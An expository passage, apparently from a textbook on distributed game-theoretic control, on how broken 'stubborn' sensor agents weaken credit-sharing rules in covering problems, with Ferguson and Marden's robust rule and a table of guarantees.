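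A stubborn agent can keep other agents away from a site by making it look covered. Suppose a working sensor chooses between an empty site worth 1 and a site worth 2 with a broken sensor on it. Under marginal contribution, its share of the second site is zero, so it chooses the first, and it would do so even if the second were worth 1,000. Marginal contribution works best with blind agents in covering problems, but its guarantee falls to 0 with even one broken sensor. Under equal share, the working sensor chooses the second site if that site is worth more than 2, and under Gairing's rule if it is worth more than 2.39.

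With m stubborn agents at a site, a newcomer counts itself as user m + 1. Under Gairing's rule the decoy game is the worst case, so the guarantee is simply f(m + 1). Under equal share it is 1/(m + 2). Ferguson and Marden adapt the linear program to find better credits, using the true number of users for welfare and the inflated number for credits. For covering problems they solve it exactly:

f(j) = (m/j) × g(m) for j up to m, and f(j) = g(j) for larger j

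Here g is Gairing's list of credits. The guarantees for any number of working agents are:

| Most stubborn agents at a site | Marginal contribution | Equal share | Gairing's rule | Robust rule | Robust rule if nothing is broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.632 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.418 | 0.418 | 0.632 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.254 | 0.304 | 0.590 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.180 | 0.236 | 0.567 |
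| 5 | 0 | 0.143 | 0.113 | 0.162 | 0.544 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.058 | 0.090 | 0.524 |

Gairing's rule needs no change for one stubborn agent, but with three or more it does worse than equal share. The robust rule for m stubborn agents splits a site's value equally among up to m users and gives each user in a larger group somewhat less than an equal share. For m = 3, scaled so that a lone user gets 1, each user's credit in groups of one to five is 1, 0.5, 0.333, 0.236 and 0.182, compared with 1, 0.418, 0.254, 0.180 and 0.139 under Gairing's rule. Ferguson and Marden note in their slides that a more robust design gives more credit for overlap. The higher credits give a working agent more reason to check a valuable site that already appears to have users.

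The drawback is more crowding when every agent works. A designer can compromise by taking a weighted average of the two lists. For m = 3, an even mix guarantees 0.602 if every agent works and 0.205 if three stubborn agents can share a site. Ferguson and Marden prove that these mixtures achieve the best possible trade-off in covering problems.

They also consider agents that each fail to contribute with some probability q. If failures are independent, a site with k agents produces its value with probability 1 − qᵏ, which is the vehicle-target formula with success probability 1 − q. The earlier linear program therefore applies, and as in the two-vehicle example, the resulting rule rewards overlap more when agents can fail. Ferguson's numerical results show a similar trade-off, in which a rule designed for failures loses some welfare when none occur.
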